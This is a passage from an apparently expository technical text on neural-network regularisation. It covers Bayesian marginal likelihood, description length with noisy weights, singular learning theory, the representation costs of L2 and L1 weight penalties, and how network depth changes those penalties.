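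The marginal likelihood also differs from predictive accuracy. MacKay points out that two models can have identical best-fitting curves, and so identical errors on new data, while the one that was more flexible before seeing the data has the lower marginal likelihood. The marginal likelihood depends on the whole model, including its prior, not just the fitted function.

### Using the Occam factor to set the weight decay

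The width term matters when an analyst has to choose λ. Minimising NLL + (λ/2) Σ w² over both λ and the weights would always give λ = 0, because removing the penalty can only lower the total. The marginal likelihood prevents this because a small λ means a broad prior, and the charge grows as the posterior becomes narrower relative to the prior.

Following Gull, MacKay showed that at the best λ

λ Σ w² = γ

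where γ is the effective degrees of freedom of ridge regression, which MacKay describes as the number of parameters that the data determine well. The rule is easy to interpret, because it sets the prior variance 1/λ to Σ w²/γ, the average squared weight with γ in place of the number of weights. In practice one starts with a guess, fits the model, sets λ to γ/Σ w², and repeats until λ settles.

For the three directions with d² = 100, 10 and 1, the rule gives λ ≈ 5.2 if all the least-squares coefficients are 0.5, and λ ≈ 1.2 if they are all 1. Larger coefficients imply a broader prior and so a weaker penalty. MacKay's demonstration used 60 radial basis functions on the 37 points. The marginal likelihood peaked at λ = 2.5, with a one-standard-deviation range from 1.3 to 5.0. MacKay also measured prediction error on two test sets, each more than twice the size of the training set. The values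 of λ that minimised the error on each set fell on either side of the peak, further apart than the width of that range. So the method chose λ about as well as a large held-out sample would have, without using any held-out data.

Choosing λ by marginal likelihood works well only if the prior is sensible. MacKay warns that with a poor regulariser the Bayesian λ will often not be the best for prediction, and reports that this happened with neural networks. The companion paper, *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, finds a good correlation between marginal likelihood and generalisation only for models well matched to the problem. MacKay considers the failures useful because they show that the prior is wrong. An engineer who only wants a good λ may prefer cross-validation.

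### What happens when the parameters change

A MAP estimate is the peak of a density, and that peak can move when the same beliefs are expressed with a different parameter. With a uniform prior on θ, the coin's posterior is proportional to θ⁷(1−θ)³ and peaks at θ = 0.7. If we instead describe the coin by its log-odds, φ = ln(θ/(1−θ)), the prior density over φ gains a factor of θ(1−θ), because equal steps in φ cover less of θ near 0 and 1. The posterior over φ is then proportional to θ⁸(1−θ)⁴ and peaks at θ = 0.667, even though the data and prior beliefs are the same.

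The marginal likelihood is 1/1320 in both cases, because an integral does not depend on the choice of variable. The Laplace approximation does depend on it slightly, giving a negative log marginal likelihood of 7.12 nats for θ and 7.21 for φ, against the exact 7.19.

Plain rescaling multiplies a density by a constant, which leaves the peak where it was if the analyst converts the prior too. Applying the same λ to the rescaled weights unintentionally changes the prior instead. In the earlier example, with an N(0, 1) prior and a posterior width of 0.1, dividing the input by 10 makes the weight needed for the same predictions 10 times larger and its square 100 times larger. With λ still at 1, the estimate drops from 1 to 0.5 in the original units.

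Engineers can write the same neural network layer in several equivalent ways, each with its own weights to decay. A statement like "small weights are more probable" therefore means little until someone specifies the parametrisation.

### Description length and noisy weights

The same complexity charge can be derived from data compression. If a sender and a receiver agree on a probability distribution, the best code for an outcome of probability p takes −ln p nats. Rissanen's minimum description length principle selects the model that gives the shortest total message, consisting of the model and then the data given the model. MacKay notes that the negative log marginal likelihood is the length of the ideal message, and sees no advantage in the coding version. For neural networks, however, the coding version has the advantage of showing which part of the charge weight decay leaves out.

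Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, start with the simplest code. The sender rounds every weight to a grid of spacing t and codes it with a Gaussian prior of mean zero and standard deviation σₚ. A weight w then costs

−ln t + ln(σₚ√(2π)) + w²/(2σₚ²)

Only the last term depends on w, so minimising the message length is ordinary weight decay. But with t = 0.001 and σₚ = 1, a weight of 1 takes 8.3 nats to encode, and the squared term accounts for 0.5 of them. The rest are used to specify the weight to a fixed precision. Hinton and van Camp call this "a terrible waste of bits", because some weights can be very imprecise without affecting the predictions.

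Their remedy is to make the weights noisy. Training finds a Gaussian distribution Q for each weight, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, instead of a single value. Sending a noisy weight looks more expensive than sending a precise one, but the bits-back argument shows otherwise:

1. The sender uses a string of random bits to draw a precise value w from Q.
2. The sender transmits w with the prior P, at a cost of −ln t − ln P(w), and then the errors that the network makes with these weights.
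3. The receiver reconstructs the correct outputs, runs the same learning algorithm on them and so recovers Q.
4. Knowing Q and w, the receiver can work out which random bits the sender used. This delivers −ln t − ln Q(w) nats of other information for free, which the sender subtracts from the bill.

The grid spacing cancels. On average the cost is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between Q and P, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For two Gaussians, with the prior centred on zero, it is

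ln(σₚ/σ) + (σ² − σₚ²)/(2σₚ²) + μ²/(2σₚ²)

Weight decay penalises only the third term and omits the first two, which depend on precision. A weight that the network does not need can have μ = 0 and σ = σₚ, which makes its complexity penalty zero, whereas a parameter count would still penalise it in full.

The first example's values, σₚ = 1, σ = 0.1 and μ = 1, give 2.303 − 0.500 + 0.505 = 2.308 nats. Noise in the weight also makes the predictions worse, which in a linear model adds 0.495 nats of expected misfit. The total is 2.803 nats, the same as the L2 term plus the width term under the Laplace approximation. The two derivations agree exactly here because the posterior is Gaussian. *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) explains that, in general, the noisy-weight penalty is both a code length and a bound on the marginal likelihood. The code length is never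 less than −ln p(D), and it is longer when Q is a poor match for the true posterior.

Hinton and van Camp tested the method by predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements of each. They had only 105 training cases for a network with 521 weights, and tested it on another 420. Relative to always guessing the mean, the test error was 0.967 without any penalty and 0.317 with weight decay tuned on part of the training set. The best of five runs with noisy weights, chosen by description length, had an error of 0.286. This is weak evidence for the precision term in particular, because the noisy-weight network also had a more flexible prior, a mixture of five Gaussians fitted during training, and weight decay tuned on the test data reached 0.291.

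They also found that the shortest message came from a solution that made every weight except the output bias equal and negative. It predicted no better than the mean, and they call it "a serious embarrassment" for the principle or for their way of coding weights. The result is less surprising given that cutting the mean squared error on 105 cases to a quarter saves only (105/2) ln 4, or 73 nats, which is 0.14 nats for each of the 521 weights. To avoid this solution, they raised the charge on the weights gradually from 5% to 100% during training. Their good networks were thus local optima, which would have been rejected on message length alone.

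*Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011) extended variational inference from a few simple architectures to most networks. Dropout can also be interpreted as approximate Bayesian inference.

### When the curvature is degenerate

The derivation of the (k/2) ln n term in BIC assumes that enough data will determine every parameter. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and its Fisher information matrix, the expected curvature per observation, is always positive definite. Models that fail either condition are singular, including neural networks, hidden Markov models and mixtures of Gaussians. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) states that AIC and BIC are therefore not valid for such models.

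The ReLU unit outputs 6x for positive x whenever its two weights are positive and their product is 6. The negative log-likelihood is constant along the curve of such pairs, so its curvature in that direction is zero and more data doesn't narrow the range of pairs that fit. The determinant of J is then zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so the derivation of BIC fails.

BIC is so badly wrong because of the continuous flat directions, and symmetry between hidden units matters much less. MacKay corrects for equivalent solutions by multiplying the marginal likelihood by their number. The 1,000 hidden units of the digit-sorting network can be ordered in 1,000! ways, which adds about 5,900 nats to the log marginal likelihood, compared with a BIC charge of 4.4 million.

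Watanabe's replacement is

−ln p(D) ≈ NLL(w₀) + (learning coefficient) × ln n

where w₀ is a parameter value that brings the model as close as possible to the process that generated the data. The remaining terms grow no faster than ln ln n. The learning coefficient equals k/2 for a regular model, which gives BIC again, and it is smaller for a singular one. With a fixed prior, the L2 term belongs to the bounded remainder, just as it did in BIC.

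The learning coefficient measures how quickly the set of near-optimal parameters shrinks as the tolerance ε decreases. The set contains all parameters whose predictions are within a KL divergence of ε from the best possible. For small ε, its volume is proportional to ε raised to the power of the learning coefficient, apart from logarithmic factors. In a regular model with k = 2 parameters, the set is an ellipse whose area is proportional to ε, so the coefficient is k/2 = 1. If one of the two parameters has no effect, the set is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so the coefficient is ½. If the divergence grows as the fourth power of a single parameter, the coefficient is ¼, so even a parameter that affects the predictions can add less than the ½ that BIC assigns to each parameter.

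Watanabe works through a small network with three parameters a, b and c, whose divergence from the truth is

(ab + c)² + a²b⁴

This is zero when c = 0 and either a or b is zero, so the best parameters form two lines that cross at the origin. The learning coefficient is ¾, whereas BIC would use 3/2. With 10,000 observations, the complexity charge is 6.9 nats instead of 13.8.

For the digit-sorting network, BIC's charge is thus only an upper limit on the leading term. Random guessing has a negative log-likelihood of 138,000, so a network that fitted every image perfectly would beat it if its learning coefficient were below 138,000 / ln 60,000, or about 12,600. A regular model with about 25,000 parameters, roughly 3% of the network's 795,010, would have that learning coefficient. The theorem doesn't show whether the real network's coefficient is that low, and it describes the limit of ever more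 data for a fixed network, whereas this network has about 13 times as many parameters as images.

*Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) stresses that the learning coefficient also depends on the prior and on the unknown distribution that generated the data, not just on the architecture. The same network has a smaller learning coefficient when the true distribution is simpler. In singular models, the coefficient of ln n in the noisy-weight cost differs from the learning coefficient. It cannot be smaller, because the noisy-weight cost never falls below −ln p(D). Independent Gaussian noise on each weight is a poor fit to a posterior shaped like two crossing lines, for example.

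Because the true distribution is unknown, Watanabe proposed a way to estimate the marginal likelihood from the data. His method raises the likelihood to the power 1/ln n, which flattens the posterior, and averages the negative log-likelihood over samples from that posterior. The result, WBIC, matches the two leading terms of −ln p(D) for both regular and singular models.

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) proved that a two-part code exists whose excess length, compared with a code built on the true distribution, grows as the learning coefficient times ln n. They also argued, less formally, that the number of bits each weight in a real network needs, for a given tolerance in the loss, should rise with the learning coefficient divided by k. They tested this on the Pythia language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, by rounding the weights more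 and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. Over a long stretch of training, the precision needed rose linearly with the estimated learning coefficient (R² = 0.98, after leaving some checkpoints out of the fit). The estimates are sensitive to their settings, and the true values for models of this size are unknown, so the agreement is evidence that the estimates track some real aspect of complexity, but it does not show that they measure it accurately.

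A trained network can overfit substantially even when its learning coefficient is small, because the coefficient describes an average over the posterior, while ordinary training returns one weight vector. Watanabe notes that in a regular model with k parameters, the maximum-likelihood fit exceeds the true parameters' log-likelihood on the training data by k/2 on average, and in a singular model by much more. This is consistent with Zhou and Landsittel's finding that some small networks had more effective degrees of freedom than parameters. The flat directions that shorten a network's description also give the optimiser more ways to fit noise. An L2 penalty limits this but measures neither the learning coefficient nor the amount of overfitting.

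## How an L2 penalty on weights becomes a cost on the function

The L2 penalty for a function can vary with the weights that produce it, as it does for the ReLU unit that outputs 6x. But training minimises the sum of the loss and the penalty, so at the minimum only the smallest penalty for each function matters. This smallest penalty can serve as a measure of the function's complexity, and mathematicians have derived it for some architectures.

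### Representation cost

The representation cost of a function f is the smallest weight penalty with which a given architecture can compute it:

R(f) = the minimum of ½ Σ w² over all weights that compute f

Minimising the penalised loss then splits into two steps, which are to find the cheapest weights for each function and to choose among the functions. The objective

NLL(w) + (λ/2) Σ w²

has the same minimum as

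NLL(f) + λ R(f)

The second line is a classical penalised likelihood with R(f) in place of a roughness integral, and identical functions now receive the same penalty. Like any MAP estimate, it does not depend on how many other weight vectors compute the same function.

Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, derived R(f) for networks with one input and one hidden layer. They allowed any number of hidden units and left the biases out of the penalty, as most of the work below does. With N training examples, about N hidden units are enough to reach the same minimum as a network of unlimited width.

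### Rebalancing a unit

Take one hidden unit, v max(0, w·x + b), where w is the vector of incoming weights, b the bias and v the outgoing weight. Multiply w and b by a positive number c and divide v by c. The output does not change, because max(0, cz) equals c max(0, z). The unit's contribution to half the sum of squares becomes

½ (c²‖w‖² + v²/c²)

where ‖w‖ is the length of w, the square root of its sum of squares. The two terms in the bracket have a fixed product, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. The best c therefore makes the incoming and outgoing weights equally large, and the contribution falls to

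|v| ‖w‖

If the unit that outputs 6x has weights of 1 and 6, half the sum of their squares is 18.5. With weights of 2 and 3 it is 6.5, and with both weights equal to √6 it is 6.

Summed over units, the L2 penalty on the weights becomes λ Σ |v| ‖w‖. If we rescale each unit's incoming weights to length 1, this is λ times the sum of the absolute outgoing weights. That is a lasso penalty in which the predictors are all possible ReLU units with incoming weights of length 1, and the coefficients are the outgoing weights. So an L2 penalty on the weights acts as an L1-type penalty over units, and it can remove units.

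In linear regression an L2 penalty never sets a coefficient to exactly zero, but it can keep a hidden unit at zero. This is because the unit's effect depends on the product of two weights, its incoming weight w and its outgoing weight v. Suppose λ = 1 and the fit improves by 0.5 times vw. Raising both weights from 0 to 0.1 raises vw to only 0.01, which improves the negative log-likelihood by 0.005 but adds 0.01 to the penalty, so the unit stays at zero. A lasso coefficient with a least-squares estimate of 0.5 stays at zero for the same reason.

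The penalty treats each unit's incoming weights as a block. It removes whole units and, unlike an L1 penalty on the same weights, does not tend to remove single connections.

### One input: total bending

With one input, a unit's kink changes the slope of the function by v|w|, so the unit's penalty |v||w| is the size of that change. The sum of these penalties is at least the total size of the slope changes in the function. This total is ∫ |f″(x)| dx, where the second derivative at a kink is treated as a spike whose area is the change in slope.

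There is a second lower bound. Each unit is flat on one side of its kink and has slope vw on the other, so the function's slope at the far left plus its slope at the far right equals Σ vw, which cannot exceed Σ |v||w|. Savarese and colleagues proved that the larger of the two bounds is exactly the cost:

R(f) = max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx , |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| )

The second term matters most for straight lines. A line of slope a does not bend, so its first term is zero, but its second is 2|a| because the network needs one unit for the right half of the line and another for the left, and each adds |a|. If the inputs lie in a bounded range, one unit is enough, because its kink can sit outside the range. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (Martinet and Bungert, 2026) uses this construction, which reduces the penalty on a line to |a|. Either way, only constant functions have zero penalty,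 whereas the smoothing spline penalty is zero for every straight line.

Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, remove the penalty on straight lines by adding a single linear unit to the network and exempting its weights from the L2 penalty. For a network with one input, the remaining penalty on the function is its total bending.

### Beside the smoothing spline

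The smoothing spline penalty, λ ∫ m″(x)² dx, differs from the network's penalty only in squaring m″(x). The table compares four functions whose slope rises from 0 to 1 in different ways.

| How the slope rises from 0 to 1 | Kinks | Network's charge | Spline's charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one kink of size 1 | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| In ten kinks of size 0.1 | 10 | 1 | infinite |
| Evenly over a width of 0.1 | none | 1 | 10 |
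| Evenly over a width of 10 | none | 1 | 0.1 |

The L2 penalty adds up the sizes of the changes in the function's slope. One kink of size 1 therefore has the same penalty as ten kinks of size 0.1 in the same direction, and any curve whose slope only rises from 0 to 1 has a penalty of 1. Unlike the spline penalty, the L2 penalty is no larger for an abrupt turn than for a gradual one. Bends in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling, so a zigzag whose ten kinks take the slope from 0 to 1 and back five times has a penalty of 10.

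The network penalises a function's bending as the lasso penalises coefficients, while the spline penalises it as ridge regression does. Because the spline's penalty is squared, it is smaller when a change in slope is spread out, so a spline fitted to data with one sharp turn tends to round the turn off. A network can put a single kink there without increasing its penalty.

Savarese and colleagues also proved that, for any λ and any of the usual losses, some global minimum of the penalised fit is piecewise linear, with at most N+1 pieces and kinks only at the N data points. With a tiny λ, the fit connects the data points with straight lines, so it also fits the noise. This solution is usually not the only one. They trained networks with 20 and with 100 hidden units on the same ten points with λ = 10⁻⁵. Both reached the minimum cost of 4.35 but computed different functions, because a sharp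 bend and a gradual one can have the same cost.

### Several inputs

With two inputs, each hidden unit folds the function along a straight line that runs all the way across the plane. With more inputs, it folds the function along a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. Ongie and colleagues found the correct expression for the penalty on the function using the Radon transform, which describes a function by its integrals over all such lines or surfaces. The penalty can't be written as a total of the size of the second derivatives. Savarese and colleagues showed this with a bump-shaped function that has a positive penalty even though every such total, suitably normalised, is zero.

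Some of their results fit an intuitive idea of complexity. The penalty on a bump of fixed height is inversely proportional to its radius. Every sufficiently smooth function has a finite penalty, though the smoothness required increases with the number of inputs.

The cost does not always match intuitive ideas of simplicity. In a network with one hidden layer, a piecewise linear function of two or more variables that is zero outside a bounded region generally has infinite cost. One example is the pyramid max(0, 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|), whose edges end at its base, while the folds of hidden units extend forever. With a second hidden layer, four units can compute |x₁| and |x₂| and a fifth can combine them into the pyramid. After rebalancing, half the sum of squared weights is about 3.8. Most people would call a pyramid a simple shape, so the infinite cost is better read as a limitation of networks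 with one hidden layer than as a measure of the pyramid's complexity.

Ongie and colleagues also proved that this cost is not a kernel norm, the type of penalty used in smoothing splines. An L2 penalty on the weights is therefore not a classical squared roughness penalty written in other variables, even though it squares the weights.

### What depth does to the penalty

The effect of depth is easiest to see without any non-linear units. Suppose a signal passes through L layers with a single weight in each, so that the output is px, where p is the product of the L weights. The rebalancing argument applies again: the sum of squares is smallest when all the weights have the same size, |p|^(1/L), and is then

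L |p|^(2/L)

| Layers | Smallest sum of squares, p = 0.01 | Smallest sum of squares, p = 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 3.98 | 10 | 0.40 |

With two layers, the L2 penalty on a weight product of 0.01 is a hundredth of the penalty on a product of 1. With ten layers it is 40%, and with a hundred layers 91%. As the number of layers L grows, the penalty divided by L approaches 1 for any non-zero product and stays at 0 for a zero product. The scaled penalty therefore approaches a count of the non-zero effects, which is what AIC penalises.

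A "diagonal" linear network gives each input its own chain of weights, and the chains meet only at the output. Dai, Karzand and Srebro (2021), in *Representation Costs of Linear Neural Networks*, proved that an L2 penalty on the weights of such a network with L layers is equivalent to a penalty of L Σ |β|^(2/L) on the coefficients β of the function it computes. This is Tibshirani's family of penalties on the sum of |β|^q, with q = 2/L. One layer gives ridge regression, two give the lasso, and each further layer moves the penalty closer to subset selection.

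The resulting penalty on the function depends heavily on how the units are connected, even among networks that can compute the same linear functions. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer and there is one output, Dai and colleagues' formula becomes L‖β‖^(2/L), where ‖β‖ is the root of the sum of squared coefficients. At any depth, this ranks linear functions exactly as ridge regression does, so no coefficient gets pushed to zero. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position of the input, depth makes the penalty favour functions made of few frequencies.

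Depth also lowers the penalty on large effects. For weights whose product is 100, the smallest possible sum of squares is 200 with two layers and about 25 with ten. Dai and colleagues found a related pattern in linear residual networks, which have shortcuts around some of their layers. The penalty approaches that of the shortest route through the network for very small functions and that of the longest route for very large ones.

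### From products to ranks

A linear function with several inputs and outputs is a matrix, and its singular values σ measure how strongly it scales inputs along separate orthogonal directions. The smallest sum of squared weights with which a fully connected linear network of L layers can compute this function is L Σ σ^(2/L). With two layers, this is twice the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. With more layers, the exponent 2/L is below one, and Σ σ^(2/L) is a power of a Schatten quasi-norm.

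In a two-layer linear network, a matrix with two singular values of 1 and a matrix with a single non-zero singular value of 2 both have a minimum L2 penalty of 4. With four layers the penalties are 8 and 5.7, and with ten layers they are 20 and 11.5, so the rank-1 matrix has the lower penalty in deeper networks. As depth increases, the penalty per layer tends to the number of non-zero singular values, which is the rank of the matrix. Rank is close to a classical parameter count. A 100 × 100 matrix has 10,000 entries, but one of rank 1 has only 199 free parameters and one of rank 2 has 396.

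Something similar happens with non-linear units. Ongie and Willett (2022), in *The Role of Linear Layers in Nonlinear Interpolating Networks*, studied ReLU networks with extra linear layers. They found that, among functions that pass through the training data, the one with the smallest L2 penalty on the weights varies only along directions in a low-dimensional subspace of the input space.

Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, treated networks in which every layer is non-linear, and needed a notion of rank for functions that are not matrices. There are two candidates:

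- The Jacobian rank is the number of independent directions in which the output can move when the input moves slightly, taken at the point where this number is largest.
- The bottleneck rank is the smallest k for which the function splits into two piecewise linear stages with only k numbers passing between them.

Jacot proved that, as depth grows, the smallest sum of squared weights per layer approaches a limit between the two ranks. The upper bound, the bottleneck rank k, comes from a construction in which the first few layers compress the input into k numbers, the middle layers copy those numbers forward, and the last few layers expand them into the output. Copying one number takes one weight of size 1, so each middle layer adds k to the sum of squared weights. In a very deep network nearly all layers are middle layers, so the average per layer approaches k. Jacot's conjecture that the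 limit always equals the bottleneck rank is still unproved.

An approximate form of the cost per layer, which Jacot offers as a heuristic and not a theorem, is

k + (1/L) × (cost of squeezing + cost of expanding)

This penalty looks more like a classical one than anything an L2 penalty produces in a shallow network, because its main term counts dimensions. A smaller term penalises the shape of the two stages.

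A strong preference for low rank can produce a function whose rank is too low. A function of bottleneck rank 1 can fit any finite set of training examples by mapping the inputs to separate points on a line and then mapping those points to the outputs. In a deep enough network, the global minimum of the penalised loss is therefore close to rank 1 whatever the data. With more data, however, a rank-1 fit needs larger weights. If the true function has rank k, the rank-1 function has to trace a curve through all N outputs, and the length of the shortest such curve grows as N^(1−1/k). For k = 2, going from 100 to 10,000 examples makes the curve ten times longer, which requires steep slopes. Jacot therefore argues that the global minimum has the right rank over a range of intermediate depths, which is wider for larger data sets.

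In one of Jacot's experiments in that range, a network with 13 layers of weights learned a rank-4 function from 50 inputs to 50 outputs using 500 examples, and its middle layers ended up with approximately four dimensions.

### Two theories of deep ReLU networks from 2026

For ReLU networks with many layers, no one has a formula like the one for total bending. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (Ongie and Parhi, 2026) instead proves general properties of the cost, defined as the sum of squared weights divided by the number of layers, L. For two layers, this is the R(f) above.

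Doubling a function multiplies its L2 penalty by 2^(2/L), where L is the number of layers. The factor is 2 with two layers and about 1.15 with ten, so in a deep network the penalty depends much more on whether the function has any effect than on how large the effect is.

With more than two layers, and at least two inputs and two outputs, the cost is also not convex, so the average of two functions can have a higher cost than either. Suppose one function sends the inputs (x₁, x₂) to the outputs (max(0, x₁), 0) and another sends them to (0, max(0, x₂)). Each has cost 1 at any depth, but their average has cost 1 with two layers, 1.41 with four and 1.74 with ten. This cannot happen with ridge regression, the lasso or the smoothing spline, because their penalties are convex. It does happen in subset selection, where the average of two models with one different predictor each has two predictors.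 With one hidden layer and a convex loss, convexity of the cost guarantees that the search for the best function has no local minima that are not global, although the search for the best weights may have some. This guarantee does not extend to deeper networks.

Ongie and Parhi also prove that some optimal function needs at most N² units in each hidden layer, where N is the number of training examples. Widening the layers beyond that does not lower the minimum of the penalised loss, however many parameters it adds. This is the clearest difference from AIC and BIC, which penalise each added parameter. However, N² is a worst-case bound: for the 60,000 images of the digit data set, it is 3.6 billion units per layer, while the digit-sorting network has 1,000.

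Adding layers never turns a finite cost into an infinite one. *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2024) had already shown that functions with a low cost in two layers also have a low cost in three, because the third layer can copy its input. The reverse is false, since the pyramid has a finite cost with three layers but an infinite cost with two. Whether a fourth or fifth layer gives more functions a finite cost is an open question.

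Depth can make the L2 penalty small for some very jagged functions. The tent map, 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − ½), rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it five times in succession gives a sawtooth with 16 teeth and 31 kinks, each of which changes the slope by 64. The sizes of these slope changes add up to 1,984, which is also the smallest possible value of half the sum of squared weights for a network with one hidden layer that computes the sawtooth. A network with five hidden layers of two units each computes the same function with half the sum of squares at about 65, so at the same regularisation strength its L2 penalty is about 30 times smaller.

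In *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) attribute reductions of this kind in the penalty to rescaling that compounds from layer to layer. Doubling every weight in a ten-layer network without biases multiplies its output by 1,024 but its sum of squared weights by only 4. Their own complexity measure prevents this. For ReLU networks it equals the path norm, which multiplies the absolute weights along each route from input to output and adds up the products, so doubling the output always doubles the measure. They prove that, with a single input, depth then lowers a function's complexity by at most a fixed factor that does not depend on the number of layers. With several inputs, functions of bounded complexity cannot oscillate rapidly in any direction.

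The path norm is thus the better candidate for measuring a function's complexity, but an ordinary L2 penalty is not a penalty on the path norm. Nakhleh and Nowak show that networks with a bounded weight penalty, suitably normalised, also have a bounded path norm, so the complexity limits that follow from a bounded path norm apply to them too. A bounded path norm does not imply a bounded weight penalty, however, and the L2 penalty still penalises the compounding of weights across layers less than the path norm does.

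A ReLU network divides its input space into regions on which it is linear. Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, measure how densely the boundaries between these regions are packed near the data, averaged over small random changes to the biases, and prove that the representation cost puts an upper limit on this density. Because of the averaging, a boundary counts for less when its unit responds weakly to the input, so the result does not conflict with ten small kinks having the same representation cost as one large one.

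### What training actually finds

These results all describe the best possible weights, but rebalancing applies wherever the gradient of the penalised loss is zero. At any such point, each unit's incoming and outgoing weights have equal size, because rescaling them leaves the misfit unchanged and so the penalty must be flat in that direction. A ReLU network trained with an L2 penalty until it settles should therefore have a penalty of |v|‖w‖ on every unit, even at a poor local minimum. The argument does not hold for networks with normalisation layers, where rescaling has a different effect.

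It is much less certain that training then finds the function with the smallest penalty. Jacot never saw gradient descent reach a solution whose rank was too low, even in very deep networks where the theory puts the global minimum near rank 1, and suspects that training stops at one of the many local minima. In this case missing the global minimum was an advantage. Savarese and colleagues trained networks with two, three and four hidden layers on their ten points. The resulting functions still minimised total bending, the penalty for one hidden layer, so the low-penalty sawtooths that depth allows did not appear. That was a single small example, and nothing in its data favoured an oscillating function.

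Without a penalty, a network of fixed width may have no best-fitting weights. Martinet and Bungert proved that such weights exist for networks with one hidden layer, and that as the L2 penalty shrinks to zero, the optimal networks approach one with the smallest possible weights among those that fit best. For networks with two hidden layers of four and six units, they constructed a target function that the networks can approximate as closely as one likes, in both values and slopes, but never match. As the fit to this function improves, the weights grow without limit.

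Representation cost is also less informative about networks trained without a penalty. With losses such as cross-entropy, gradient descent tends towards solutions of small norm anyway, which is why many of these papers present their results as theories of implicit regularisation. Gradient descent behaves differently with squared error. In *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?*, Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026) study which solutions it can settle on without becoming unstable, in networks with one hidden layer whose units each receive only a small patch of the input. They derive a limit on Σ |v| ‖w‖ g, where the factor g varies between units, depends on the data and is close to zero for a unit that responds to few of the patches. Such units add almost nothing to the sum, and for some data sets a network built from them can fit every training example exactly and still be stable.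 Under an explicit L2 penalty, each of those units would add its full |v|‖w‖, however rarely it responds.

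## What an L1 penalty does inside a network

Rebalancing makes an L2 penalty on a ReLU network act like a lasso over hidden units. The same rebalancing makes an L1 penalty heavier than the lasso on small effects and lighter on large ones.

### Rebalancing under an L1 penalty

In a chain of L layers with one weight in each, equal weights give the smallest sum of absolute weights, just as they do for squares. For a product of p, that sum is

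L |p|^(1/L)

With two layers this is 2√|p|. An L2 penalty gives the exponent 2/L instead of 1/L, so an L1 penalty on two layers has the same exponent as an L2 penalty on four. For a hidden ReLU unit, |p| becomes the absolute outgoing weight times the sum of the absolute incoming weights.

A square-root penalty is lower when the same total effect is concentrated in fewer units. It is 4 for one unit with an effect of 4, 5.7 for two units with effects of 2, and 8 for four units with effects of 1. An L2 penalty is 4 for all three arrangements.

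The table shows the best product p for a two-layer chain with λ = 1 and a misfit of ½(a − p)², where a is the least-squares estimate of the effect.

| Least-squares effect | L2 on both layers | L1 on both layers | Subset selection by AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.35 | 3 |
| 10 | 9 | 9.68 | 10 |

The L2 column shows ordinary soft thresholding. The L1 column is closer to subset selection, since it drops every effect below 2.38 and shrinks large effects only a little.

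The drawback is that gradient descent can get stuck at zero. When both weights are tiny, increasing them improves the fit in proportion to their product, but raises the L1 penalty in proportion to their sizes. With a least-squares effect of 10, gradient descent that starts with both weights at 0.05 shrinks them to zero, although the best solution would cut the misfit from 50 to 0.05 while adding a penalty of only 6.2. Under an L2 penalty of the same strength, both weights would grow.

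Pieper and Petrosyan (2020), in *Nonconvex Penalization for Sparse Neural Networks*, looked for a penalty between the lasso and a square-root penalty. They point out that a lasso over units does not push near-duplicate units to merge, because splitting a unit in two adds nothing to the penalty and may improve the fit. With 5,000 noisy data points and one input variable, the lasso kept clusters of units with very small weights. A penalty that grows like a logarithm gave a similar fit with far fewer units. They rejected the square root because its slope at zero is infinite, which always makes the empty network a local solution.

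### Weights, units and activations

People use the name "L1 regularisation" for penalties on three different things.

- An L1 penalty on individual weights, λ Σ |w|, removes single connections.
- A group penalty adds up the lengths (unsquared) of blocks of weights, such as all the weights into one unit or out of one input. It removes whole blocks.
- An activation penalty adds up the absolute outputs of the units over the training examples. It keeps most units silent on any given example, but does not remove any weights.

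Suppose a unit has incoming weights of 3 and 4, so its L1 penalty is 7λ and its group penalty is 5λ. Changing the weights to 5 and 0 lowers the L1 penalty to 5λ but leaves the group penalty unchanged, so only the L1 penalty favours dropping a connection. The activation penalty depends on the unit's outputs on the data. If the unit outputs 2 on one example in a thousand and zero on the rest, its average activation penalty is 0.002λ, however large its weights are.

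Only the first two penalise the parameters, as in classical statistics. The third limits how much of the network each example uses, but a network with sparse activations can still compute a very complicated function.

### Why gradient descent misses zero

The slope of λ|w| is λ for positive w and −λ for negative w, however small w is. Gradient descent therefore keeps taking steps of a similar size near zero and overshoots it. For example, if a weight has a least-squares value of 0.5 and λ = 1, the penalised optimum is exactly zero. Starting from 0.03 with a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent moves to −0.023, then 0.129, 0.066, 0.010 and back below zero. A smaller learning rate makes these oscillations smaller but does not stop them, and the randomness of small batches adds to them.

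A proximal step avoids the problem. It takes a gradient step on the misfit alone, then applies soft thresholding with a threshold equal to the learning rate times λ. The gradient step moves the weight from 0.03 to 0.077. This is below the threshold of 0.1, so soft thresholding sets the weight to exactly zero, where it stays.

Ziyin and Wang (2022), in *spred*, fixed the problem without changing the optimiser. They replaced each weight w with a product of two weights, u·s, and put an ordinary L2 penalty of strength λ on both factors. By the rebalancing argument, this amounts to an L1 penalty of λ|w|. They proved that, for a general loss, every local minimum of the new problem corresponds to a local minimum of the L1 problem and vice versa, so the extra weights add no bad solutions.

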